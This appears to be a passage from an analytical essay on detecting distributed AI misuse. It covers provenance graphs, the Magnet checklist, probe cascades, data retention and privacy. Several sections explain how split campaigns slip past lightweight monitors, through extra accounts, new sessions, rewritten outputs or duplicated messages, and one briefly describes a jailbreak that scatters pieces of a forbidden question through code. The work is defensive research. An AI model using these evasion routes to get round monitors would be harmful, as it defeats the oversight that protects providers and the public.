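score = S₁^1.1 × S₂^1.2 × … × S₇^1.7

In one of the test attacks, a malicious website installed a program that contacted the attacker, explored the computer, sent out a company secret and was then deleted. The seven stages scored 10, 6, 1, 8, 1, 8 and 6, which gives an overall score of about 1.16 million. Without the deletion, the score would have been about 55,000. A single low-severity event in the first stage scores about 2. Multiplying therefore makes a long chain stand out even if no event in it is conclusive.

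The data came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had professional testers attack computers that were also in ordinary use. The testers carried out nine attacks on seven computers over 20 days, and these made up less than 0.001% of the records. The attacks scored between 608 and 4.6 million, while the highest score for harmless activity was 338. Any threshold between 338 and 608 would have separated the two perfectly, but the researchers could see this only after scoring both.

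A two-week live test is stronger evidence, because the researchers fixed the settings beforehand and didn't know what the attackers would do. The researchers noticed no missed attacks. Administrators logging in remotely caused some false alarms, but the paper doesn't report how many. The live threshold of 1,378 would have missed the weakest of the nine earlier attacks, which stopped before it did any harm. HOLMES raised no alarms in two more weeks of purely harmless activity.

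HOLMES's most useful property for detecting slow misuse is that it links events by cause rather than by time. An intruder therefore gains nothing by waiting a month between steps, as long as the graph still goes back that far. HOLMES keeps the graph in memory, so the more computers it monitors, the fewer days of history fit.

An intruder who breaks in twice by unconnected routes is harder to catch because the break-ins form two separate chains, each with a lower score. The phisher's three accounts have the same effect.

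A provider has no record of how files move on a user's computer, but it can sometimes see its model's output reappear in a later prompt. If the model writes a login page for one account and another account later pastes in the same page, information has probably passed between them. Some sessions in Isak and Dressman's test attacks started from an earlier session's output. A long exact match would be good evidence of a connection, though colleagues also share code and many people copy the same public templates. An actor could avoid a match by rewriting the page before reusing it.

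### Rechecking the near-perfect results

Many later detectors replaced hand-written rules with neural networks that learn what normal activity looks like, and several had near-perfect reported results. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading systems in one framework and concluded that these systems are not viable for practical use.

Part of the problem was how researchers had counted hits. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) explains that earlier studies labelled thousands of files, programs and connections in each dataset as malicious. When the team checked the data by hand, they found between 41 and 123 in each. One common method had labelled everything within two links of a malicious item as malicious, so flagging harmless neighbours counted as correct detection. Some studies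 had also trained on test data or compared a carefully tuned new system with untuned alternatives. The same system could also give very different results from one run to the next.

*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examines a detector called ThreaTrace, which had a reported precision of 93.8% on one dataset. It raised 994 alarms, of which only seven (0.7%) were for items on its own list of malicious ones. The scoring method counted an alarm near a malicious item as detecting that item, so the 994 alarms became 12,847 correct detections.

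Bilot and colleagues also found that a simple neural network matched or beat the complex systems on five of seven datasets. However, Moon and colleagues found that the released code used the test answers to choose which saved version of the network to report. Choosing without the answers left the ranking of the detectors unchanged but lowered their scores by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. A programming error had also given the simple network information it shouldn't have had.

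HOLMES's tests came from the same DARPA programme as much of the data in these studies. Bilot and Pasquier cite research which found that the harmless activity in the programme's data was partly artificial and the attacks too conspicuous, so the gap between 338 and 608 might well close on a real company's computers. These studies examined detectors that learn from data, however, so they don't show that HOLMES's results are wrong.

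### A checklist for each user

Isak and Dressman apply the idea of a known plan to conversations with AI. Their detector, Magnet, uses a checklist instead of a graph:

1. Experts list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. A capability here means a usable result, such as a form that collects passwords.
2. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers, without the user's requests, and marks the listed capabilities that they show.
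3. Magnet merges the marks from all of a user's sessions. Each capability counts once, however often it appears, and the mark never expires.
4. Magnet flags the user when the marks cover a set fraction of what any one attack requires.

The phisher used three accounts, so each account gets only one mark, for the page, the email or the hosting. If one account had all three marks, a reviewer would have seen which parts of which plan were complete. Isak and Dressman tested only attackers who keep to one account, and they suggest grouping accounts by payment details or devices in future.

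They compared Magnet with a per-session detector and with a bounded memory, which shows a model the 20 messages that most resemble known attack components. The test had 336 scenarios. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one score, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0 |
| Bounded memory | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8 |
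| Magnet | about 95.5% (worked out from the other two figures) | 75.0% | 84.0 |

Looking across sessions helps a lot, but Magnet does only slightly better than the bounded memory. The percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, in which Magnet caught 126 attacks and the bounded memory caught 121. A difference of five attacks could easily be luck. In Azarafrooz's experiment, a bounded memory did better than the alternatives.

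On the same reading, Magnet wrongly flagged six of the 168 harmless cases, or 3.6%. A provider with 100 harmful accounts among 10 million would then get about 357,000 false alarms and 75 correct ones. Some of the harmless cases were failed attack attempts, though, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary users may be lower.

Isak and Dressman argue that a bounded memory is easy to overwhelm. When they added harmless sessions to the attacks, however, all three detectors held up about equally well. The bounded memory did struggle with duplicated messages, as described earlier. The full results show the share of attacks that each detector caught as the copies of one session's messages increased:

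| Copies | Bounded memory | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Magnet is clearly better at 20 and 25 copies. Below that, the results are mixed, and at 15 copies the bounded memory is nine points ahead. Copies can't add or remove marks, so Magnet's recall shouldn't change. It still moved between 62% and 73%, which suggests that the model doing the marking is inconsistent. With a sample of about 100 attacks, a nine-point gap could be chance, but a gap of more than 20 points probably isn't.

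### Busy users complete the checklist by accident

Permanent marks make Magnet hard to outwait, but honest users collect them too. Suppose that an attack has five parts and that each part turns up, independently of the others, in 1% of ordinary sessions. The chance that an honest user has all five marks after n sessions is

(1 − 0.99ⁿ)⁵

This is about 1 in 5,000 after 20 sessions and nearly half after 200. Someone who uses an AI system every working day would reach 200 sessions within a year. Ten colleagues who share an account would reach that total after 20 sessions each, and a provider that merges the marks of linked accounts would create the same problem. Isak and Dressman's dilution test doesn't measure this, because it added harmless sessions to attacks and did not include honest users with long histories.

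Expiry, ordering and rarity could all reduce these false alarms. The table shows the chance that an honest user has been flagged by then, under the same assumptions:

| When Magnet raises an alarm | After 20 sessions | After 200 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Any four of the five parts | 1 in 210 | 86% |
| All five parts | 1 in 5,000 | 49% |
| All five within the last 20 sessions | 1 in 5,000 | Just under 1% |
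| All five in a set order | 1 in 730,000 | 5% |
| All five, if one part is 100 times rarer than the others | 1 in 450,000 | 1% |

Expiry is simple and works well against accidents, but it loses the main advantage of permanent marks, because an actor who works slowly enough can outlast any window, whether it is measured in days or sessions.

Requiring steps to appear in a set order makes sense only where one step depends on another. A phisher can ask for the page, the email and the hosting in any order and combine them later, so a rule that required one particular order would miss most phishing campaigns. A provider could require only the order set by dependencies in the attack graph, but for phishing this means little more than the page being online before the link is sent.

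Rarity is the best of the three where it applies. A part that honest people almost never ask for should count for far more than a login page, but Magnet counts all the parts of an attack equally. A provider can estimate how rare each part is from its own traffic. Weighting by rarity doesn't help if every part is common, as in the phishing project.

A consistency check could also reduce false alarms. Ning and colleagues require linked attacks to involve matching addresses, and a provider could similarly require all the parts of a suspected plan to concern the same company. A freelancer who builds a login page for a bakery and writes an email for a dentist would then no longer set off an alarm. A web agency that does everything for one client still would, and a malicious actor could evade the check by leaving the company's name out until the end.

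The real numbers would also be less evenly spread than in the table. Someone who asks for login pages is more likely than other people to ask about hosting, so the false alarms would fall mostly on web developers. False alarms for hacking plans would fall mostly on security professionals.

### Capability or intent

Magnet is designed to ignore what users say they want. Isak and Dressman argue that a user can easily disguise intent by claiming to be a student or calling a fake page a demonstration, but the result has to work to be of any use to an attacker. The Cisco Talos logs support this, since many of the hackers in them simply claimed to have permission.

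A provider can't tell a phisher from a company that runs phishing drills by capability alone, because both end up with the same page and the same email. The drill company has the targeted organisation's consent, but the provider would have to check that another way, such as by verifying the customer.

Looking only at results also discards the leads in refused requests, because refusals get no mark. In Isak and Dressman's test, failed attempts to get the parts even counted as harmless.

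Isak and Dressman want to keep intent as a separate signal, which a provider can combine with accumulated capability as it sees fit. This seems right. Accumulated capability shows how much harm a user could do, which helps the provider choose whose history to review. Stated intent, past refusals and proof of permission then help the reviewer decide how to respond. Under this arrangement, a user could no longer avoid review just by falsely claiming permission.

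### Plans that nobody has listed

All these methods require someone to have written down the steps. Sheyner's program finds every route to the goal that can be built from known steps, including routes no human had thought of. Isak and Dressman compare their checklist to virus signatures, which identify known threats precisely but miss new ones. Their test covered two kinds of attack that they had themselves broken down into parts, so the 75% recall doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar plans.

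Even a known plan may have versions that the checklist omits. If the phisher collects passwords through a fake survey, a checklist that requires a login page will miss it. Broader entries, such as "a page that asks for a password", catch more versions but also flag more honest work.

A provider could have a language model write thousands of plans, but each one adds false alarms. If 1,000 plans shared no parts and each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching an honest user after 20 sessions, about 18% of honest users would match at least one. A list that long is more useful for reviewers, who can consult it after something else has drawn their attention to an account.

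Plans missing from the list matter less when a capable model reads the evidence and makes the final judgement without being limited to that list. It might recognise a plan that no expert had thought of. But the sessions it reads still have to be selected, and if the selection relies on known attack components, as in Isak and Dressman's bounded memory, the model may never see the unfamiliar parts of a plan.

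### Does an existing catalogue fit AI misuse?

For hacking, providers can start from MITRE ATT&CK, an existing catalogue of hundreds of techniques. It groups them under 14 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as getting in or stealing data. Guru and colleagues applied it to the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to the catalogue.

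All 13,873 observations of individual steps matched a category in the catalogue, and together they covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The match may partly reflect the method, since the researchers were looking for techniques as the catalogue defines them and had chosen accounts with enough detail to map.

But the number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The correlation between this score and the number of techniques was only 0.27, so the number explains about 7% of the variation in risk. The espionage campaign GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk actors used more. The number also varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's *What we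 learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

Which techniques an actor used was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, and no other technique was as good a sign of a high score. Of all the accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, so that technique would hardly distinguish one banned account from another. Anthropic designed the score, so these results partly reflect its view of what is dangerous, but they still suggest that a checklist should weight its items differently.

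GTG-1002 stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out one stage after another with little human input. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of automation because it describes what attackers do to a network, and an agent that steals a password uses the same technique as a person who does. Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE and is developing its own signals for agents that chain steps together. ATT&CK also covers only attacks on computers, so it would not help with the dating fraud or the Yemeni rocket.

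The 832 accounts can't show whether ATT&CK separates attackers from honest users, because all of them were banned. A professional tester who breaks into a client's network uses many of the same techniques in the same order. Anthropic could apply the same mapping to sessions from security professionals it has verified and count how many resemble those of the banned accounts.

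## What lightweight monitors miss

Rebuilding a plan takes a model that understands what people are working on, and running such a model on every request is expensive. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that using a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Providers therefore use a lightweight monitor, one cheap enough to run on all traffic, and pass only what it finds suspicious to a more expensive monitor. This arrangement, called a cascade, saves a lot of money, but a fragment that looks ordinary may never reach the second monitor.

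### Two cascades in use

Among the options for a monitoring system's first stage, a probe needs the least computation. A probe is a small classifier that turns a language model's activations into a score for harm. Activations are the thousands of numbers the model already computes for each token to produce its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a simple probe on one of Google's open models takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

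Their own system protects Claude against "universal jailbreaks", single methods that get dangerous answers to most questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has four steps:

1. A probe scores the exchange while Claude reads the prompt and writes the answer. It averages over recent tokens, so one odd word can't trigger it.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer goes ahead.
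3. If the score passes the threshold, a second classifier, made from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the prompt and the answer together.
4. The system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe, and refuses if the result is too high.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The system marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, fewer than one in 100 of those escalated. That many mistakes in the first stage are acceptable because an honest user whose question is escalated still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first version. In about 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks, testers found one serious weakness.

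This design addresses one small-scale version of distributed misuse, in which people scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a block of code and told Claude to put them together. The classifier has a chance to catch this because Claude reassembles the question in the conversation being monitored. It has no such chance when someone collects harmless-looking answers and combines them on their own computer. Disguising the question also made Claude less accurate. On a test of hard science questions, accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. Someone who asks ordinary questions in separate sessions avoids this loss of accuracy.

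*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google cascade that checks only prompts, looking for requests for help with cyberattacks. Prompts that a probe scores below one threshold pass without further review, those above a higher threshold count as attacks, and a language model judges the ones in between. Sending only 8% of prompts to the language model produced fewer errors, by the researchers' weighted measure, than using it for all of them, though the margins of error are wide. The researchers estimate that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash costs about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt.

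The table compares an older kind of probe, which averages over the whole prompt, with the probe they selected and with Flash:

| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks hidden in very long prompts missed | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
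| Attacks that another model had disguised missed | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in the long prompts because most of the text in each prompt was harmless code, which diluted the signs of an attack. The selected probe avoids this dilution by picking out the most suspicious short stretch of text instead of averaging. It still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, even though its input included the whole conversation.

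Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they set the thresholds. This is sensible when attacks are rare, but it means borderline prompts tend to go through.

A lightweight monitor can be more accurate than a general-purpose language model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a probe with about 350,000 parameters caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agent sessions, while the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in separate data. The probe was trained on about a million labelled passages, whereas Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. On isolated questions, the language models did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

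This probe also carries forward a summary of earlier tokens, so it can respond to harm that builds up during a session. But the summary doesn't carry over to the next session. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes on live traffic, and one of its design goals is that a probe's memory must never leak between concurrent requests. This is a good rule because it keeps one user's words from raising another user's score, but it leaves any linking of sessions to a later stage.

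### What the second stage never sees

A later stage can combine only the fragments that the first stage passes on or stores. Even a perfect correlator will miss a fragment that the first stage scores as ordinary if the provider keeps no record of it. The monitor that groups requests into clusters and the buffer of a user's most suspicious prompts both have this weakness, because what they keep depends on a lightweight score.

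Suppose that a campaign has eight fragments and that a reviewer needs at least three of them to recognise it. If the first stage keeps each fragment with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it keeps at least three is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − 8p(1 − p)⁷ − 28p²(1 − p)⁶

The three subtracted terms are the chances of keeping none, one and two. The table also shows what happens if the first stage always keeps all eight fragments or none:

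| Chance of keeping each fragment | At least three kept, if independent | At least three kept, if all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5.5% (the share that Anthropic's probe escalates) | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 2% |

If the first stage keeps 2% of ordinary requests, a fragment that looks completely ordinary also has a 2% chance of being kept. A campaign of eight such fragments is therefore no more likely to be detected than eight requests from an honest user. Among 10 million honest accounts that send eight requests each, about 4,000 would have three or more kept.

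Waiting for a longer campaign doesn't help distinguish misuse from honest use. After 100 requests, a user sending such fragments has about a 32% chance of at least three flags, the same as an honest user.

Fragments are unlikely to be independent in practice. One person writes them all, probably with the same care, and a classifier that is weak on a subject may miss every request about it. This correlation hurts the defender when the first stage is good, lowering the chance of catching the campaign from 86% to 50% in the extreme case. It helps when the first stage is poor, because the few campaigns that are flagged have all their fragments flagged together.

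The argument applies to what a provider keeps, which can be more than what it escalates. If the provider stores every session for 30 days, one escalated fragment may lead an investigator to the other seven. If each fragment has a 20% chance of being escalated, the first stage escalates at least one of the eight 83% of the time. Even at 2%, it does so 15% of the time, though the investigator would have to pick out that fragment from a huge number of escalated honest requests.

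Some customers have an agreement under which the provider stores neither prompts nor answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing monitors judged each of these customers' interactions individually, and investigators had no stored interactions to review. The same post announced a system for finding patterns across interactions.

### When the whole sequence is in one conversation

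A lightweight monitor can do very well if it receives every fragment of a harmful task. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,634 harmful tasks, including agent tasks, image requests and questions, and split each into harmless-looking parts. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

Their defence is a small language model with a carefully written prompt. Each time the user sends another part, the monitor evaluates it together with all the earlier parts. It stopped 93% of the attacks, more than Llama Guard 4 or the reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many random tasks. They call defending against such attacks "surprisingly easy".

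Pramod and colleagues turned the agent tasks from this collection into full transcripts and tested similar monitors. One that read the whole conversation caught about 96% of the harmful transcripts with a false positive rate of at most 10%. But its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal in only 17% of them. Nearly all the other alarms came earlier, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early alarm is much less of a problem if it only sends the session to a better monitor than if it ends the session.

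In both studies, the monitor received every part in order, from one user, in one conversation. If the phisher opens a new session for each request, the same monitor receives a request about a login page with no record of the earlier requests. It is then a per-session monitor, and its 93% result does not measure how often it would catch the phisher.

The result suggests that judging the combined fragments may be easier than gathering them, so a provider that can gather the right ones may not need its most expensive model to read them. But gathering them is difficult, and the gathered set will usually include other people's requests. The small model that Liao and colleagues used as a judge also missed many harmful fragments, even when it was given the right ones to read. Giving a monitor more history may not be enough either. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Stickland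 in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only shown more of the history missed the task, and only one that tracked suspicion as it grew caught it.

### Keeping more than a verdict

A provider can send a random share of its traffic to the expensive monitor, whatever the probe's score. If reading all traffic adds 25% to the running cost, reading 1% adds about 0.25%. But sampling individual requests seldom catches a campaign. A 1% sample has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of including at least three of eight fragments. Sampling 1% of accounts and reading all their requests works much better if the fragments are all on one account, because the chance of finding all eight is then 1%. If they are spread over three unlinked accounts, the chance of sampling all three is one in a million.

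A random sample is mainly useful for measuring what the first stage misses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a related use. Before release, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, had the new model rewrite each conversation's last answer, and graded the results automatically. From these results, it forecast that about 8.6 answers in 100,000 would break its rules on harassment. The same approach could show how many harmful requests a probe lets through, but only if the harm is visible in one conversation. Split campaigns are too rare and scattered to be counted with a sample of ordinary size. The results would come weeks or months later, in time to improve the next monitor but usually too late to stop the campaigns in the sample.

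Storing compact features helps much sooner. For each request, the provider records the probe's score, the subject, the time and perhaps the company the request concerns, instead of only noting that it passed. If each of the eight fragments gets a low score that is still twice as common for harmful fragments as for ordinary requests, the scores together multiply the odds of misuse by 256, assuming they are independent. Recording only that all eight scores were below the threshold would leave the odds almost unchanged. The provider can update the total with every request, so it can use the evidence before the campaign is over.

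Providers already have a place for such records. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google all produce a structured usage record for each request, mainly for counting tokens. With 10 million accounts and 20 requests a day, an extra 100 bytes per request comes to about 7 terabytes a year, compared with about 300 for the full text. An embedding would add several hundred bytes or more, using up some of the saved space but allowing searches by meaning. The main drawback is that a record contains only what somebody thought to include. If it doesn't note whether a page imitates a real company, nobody can find that out later, and a reviewer can't check the evidence behind an alarm. A fragment with a completely ordinary score also adds no suspicion, although its subject may still help to find it.

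A lower threshold for linked accounts makes sense because there are few of them. If the provider has linked 1,000 accounts to people it has banned, and each account sends 20 requests a day, passing half of those requests to the expensive monitor means 10,000 reviews a day. Doing the same for all 10 million accounts would mean 100 million reviews a day. In the example with eight fragments, raising the chance of keeping each fragment from 20% to 50% raises the chance of catching the campaign from 20% to 86%.

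The choice of trigger for the lower threshold affects how many honest users are monitored more closely. If a probe flags 2% of ordinary requests and the provider keeps everything an account sends after its first flag, a third of honest users would be affected within a day. A payment card shared with a banned account is a much rarer trigger, though it will also expose some banned users' relatives to closer monitoring. The lower threshold applies as soon as the provider links the accounts, but it can't recover fragments that the first stage has already dropped.

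### Stopping a request or reviewing it later

Monitors that can stop an answer have very little time to run. In OpenAI's system for its strongest GPT-5.6 models, a warning from probes pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. Other automated systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and these systems don't have to finish before the user gets a reply.

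*Undercurrent* similarly distinguishes probes that run as part of generating the answer, and can stop it before the next token, from probes that run alongside. If the probes running alongside fall behind, they lose data by default instead of slowing the model down. This is good for users, but it creates another way to lose fragments, probably when traffic is heaviest.

A provider could also review traffic in batches overnight, with the expensive model reading a whole day's sessions from one account or cluster together, including what came after a suspicious request. Later events helped a great deal in the tests of risk scoring by Uetz and colleagues. Overnight review may also be cheaper if servers are less busy then. But 10 million accounts produce about 200 billion tokens a day at the rates above, so a cheap monitor would still have to select what the model reads. Stored scores and subjects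 would give the monitor more information for that selection than a list of alarms would.

With a delay of up to a day, a review can stop some campaigns but comes too late for others. If the phisher asks for the page on Monday and the email on Thursday, a review on Thursday night could stop the sessions planned for Friday, provided the accounts are linked. But an agent that breaks into a server and copies its files within minutes will have finished long before the review.

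Rereading old traffic takes longest but can find campaigns that no monitor was looking for. When Cisco Talos or another company publishes a new attack method, a provider can search its records for people who were already using it. Anthropic's rereading of its contractors' chats shows that large searches are possible, but a year of traffic from 10 million accounts is about 73 trillion tokens. If the provider used stored features to select one request in 1,000, a model would have to read 73 billion tokens, about a third of one day's traffic.

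By then the harm may have happened months ago, but the provider can still close active accounts and warn people whose passwords are in use. This works only if the records go back far enough, and in the BRICKSTORM break-ins many organisations' logs did not. If a search finds an old campaign, the provider can also count how many of its fragments the first stage had kept, and would then be able to replace the invented probabilities in the example with measured ones.

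## Privacy costs of keeping and linking histories

Searching months of old traffic can uncover a campaign that monitoring missed at the time, but nearly all of that traffic comes from people who have done nothing wrong. The search reduces their privacy in several ways, and a measure that limits one may not limit another.

Text that a provider keeps can leak, and courts can demand it. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. The duty to keep newly deleted chats lasted until September. Those users had no part in the dispute, yet OpenAI had to keep their chats for a purpose that nobody mentioned when it collected them.

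Searching everyone's history treats every user as a possible suspect, even if only software does it. When staff follow up on the alarms, they mostly read innocent people's conversations. In the earlier base-rate example, reviewers would open about 10,000 harmless accounts to find 90 harmful ones. Higher precision therefore protects privacy as well as saving reviewers' time.

Linking also joins identities that people keep apart on purpose. A teacher may plan lessons on one account and use another to ask about leaving an abusive marriage. The link between those accounts is sensitive even if it is correct. A mistaken link may also lead to someone losing an account over what a stranger did.

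People who know that a company keeps and searches their chats may ask fewer questions. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. A company's monitoring for misuse may frighten people less than surveillance by an intelligence agency does, and no comparable study of AI chatbots appears to exist.

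### Harmless facts that add up

US lawyers use the term "mosaic theory" for the idea that harmless facts can add up to an intimate picture. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, applied the term to a new approach to the constitutional limit on government searches. Courts had always judged each step of an investigation separately, but in *United States v. Jones* (2012), where police tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, five justices considered the surveillance as a whole. Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, gives the example of a car that police might track for three minutes without a warrant but not for three months.

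*What's the Status of the Mosaic Theory After Jones?* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Justice Sotomayor worried that the government could work out people's political and religious beliefs and sexual habits from their recorded movements. Judge Sentelle of the federal appeals court in Washington had rejected this reasoning. He argued that nobody has a right to privacy in a single sighting on a public road, and Lawfare quotes him as saying, "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero."

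Methods for detecting distributed misuse exist because requests that look harmless individually are sometimes harmful together. A provider that relies only on per-session monitors assumes otherwise. But linking requests can also reveal private facts, such as a user's illness, and usually does so much sooner than it reveals a plot, because private facts are far more common than plots.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one user in 100 is pregnant. On four different days, someone asks about nausea, safe painkillers, soft cheese and parental leave, and each question is ten times as likely to come from a pregnant user as from anyone else. If the questions are independent, the odds that this user is pregnant rise from 1:99 to about 100:1. Four equally strong clues would raise the odds of a harmful project from 1:100,000 to only 1:10. Histories long enough to identify a phisher will therefore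 already have revealed many other people's secrets.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a person's past locations from a phone company. The police had obtained 127 days of records. The ruling matters for AI because the customer still had a right to privacy in data that a company had collected for its own business. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether to apply the mosaic theory, which holds that collecting many pieces of information about a person can be a search even if collecting each piece alone is not. The ruling rests on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts only the government, so it doesn't stop a provider from searching its own records.

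### Does detection require everyone's conversations?

Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that a provider can't detect the most sophisticated misuse by analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it. A stronger version of the argument, which would justify keeping everything, runs like this:

1. Some campaigns become visible only when somebody compares requests from different sessions or accounts.
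2. Comparing them requires a record of the earlier requests.
3. That record has to be the text.
4. Nobody knows in advance whose requests will matter.
5. The provider must therefore keep everyone's conversations.

The first premise is sound, although many of the published investigations began with a single suspicious request or a tip. The second is hard to deny. As Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record over time. However, the provider doesn't have to hold that record itself.

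The third premise is the weakest, because a provider can keep a running score or a checklist of capabilities without storing any text. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers whose prompts and answers it doesn't store. Without the text, however, the provider can't check an alarm or reinterpret old requests after linking two accounts. Microsoft warns that its abuse detection may be less accurate for customers who have opted out of human review.

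The fourth premise is true of fragments that look completely ordinary, but it doesn't require the provider to keep everything for every model for the same length of time. The provider could keep text only for models capable enough to make serious misuse much easier. It could also keep only text on dangerous subjects, though it would then lose the phisher's question about hosting.

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that retention is necessary for catching some campaigns, not that catching them is worth the loss of privacy. No provider appears to have published how many campaigns it found through stored text that it would have missed with scores alone. Until one does, the argument supports keeping a compact record of most requests and storing text for a limited period for the strongest models, but not keeping a permanent archive.

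### Scores, marks and embeddings are personal too

Replacing text with something smaller reduces what a reader can learn, but not always by much:

| Record | What the provider can still do | What the record can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Add up suspicion | That a classifier associated someone with, say, self-harm or weapons |
| Mark on a checklist | Recognise plans with known parts | What someone has built |
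| Embedding | Search by meaning | Often the text itself |
| Encrypted text | Everything, with the key | Nothing without the key, everything with it |

Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that a program can turn many embeddings, which are lists of numbers, back into the text they represent. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Longer texts are harder to recover, but many prompts are short, so a provider should protect stored embeddings as carefully as the prompts themselves.

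A classification score reveals less than the chat it describes, but it is difficult to contest. When Anthropic's systems flag a consumer's chat, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. A mistaken score could therefore stay on file for five years after the text that would show the mistake is deleted.

### Summaries that leave out small groups

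Some systems let a company study its traffic without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024), is the best-known early example:

1. A language model summarises what each user asked for and leaves out personal details.
2. The system groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. It drops clusters with too few chats or users, and a model describes the rest.
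4. Another model audits each description and scores it from 1 (names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (only general details).

In September 2024 Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to write search-engine spam. Although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, the pattern across accounts did, and the company removed the accounts. This early success against distributed misuse involved repetitive bulk traffic, which clustering handles well.

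Clio removes small clusters of chats, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example. A phisher with five sessions on three accounts would therefore escape detection. The minimum size protects a patient with a rare disease and hides a small campaign because both involve few chats. Lowering the minimum for investigators would expose both, so a provider would have to protect privacy by strictly limiting who sees the results.

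The minimum doesn't fully protect the patient either. It works only if the other chats in the cluster come from other people, and an attacker could send enough similar chats to fill the cluster around one victim. *CLIOPATRA* demonstrates an attack that extracts private information from Clio-style summaries. Tamkin and colleagues had themselves warned that personal details might survive several stages if the safeguards failed together, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without naming anyone in it.

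Later designs replace these rules of thumb with a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which ensures that a published result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. Urania clusters the conversations with a method that has this property, counts keywords in each cluster, adds random noise to the counts, and releases only keywords that remain common enough. A model then writes the summaries from these keywords. If the guarantee covers whole accounts, then for any possible result

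probability with the account ≤ e^ε × probability without it

where ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more privacy. (The full definition also allows a tiny chance of failure.) For three accounts together, the factor is e^(3ε), or about 20 if ε is 1. Suppose an analyst reads the output and is willing to announce a campaign that doesn't exist in one report out of 1,000. The analyst can then detect a real campaign of three accounts in at most 20 reports out of 1,000, or 2%, however clever the analysis.

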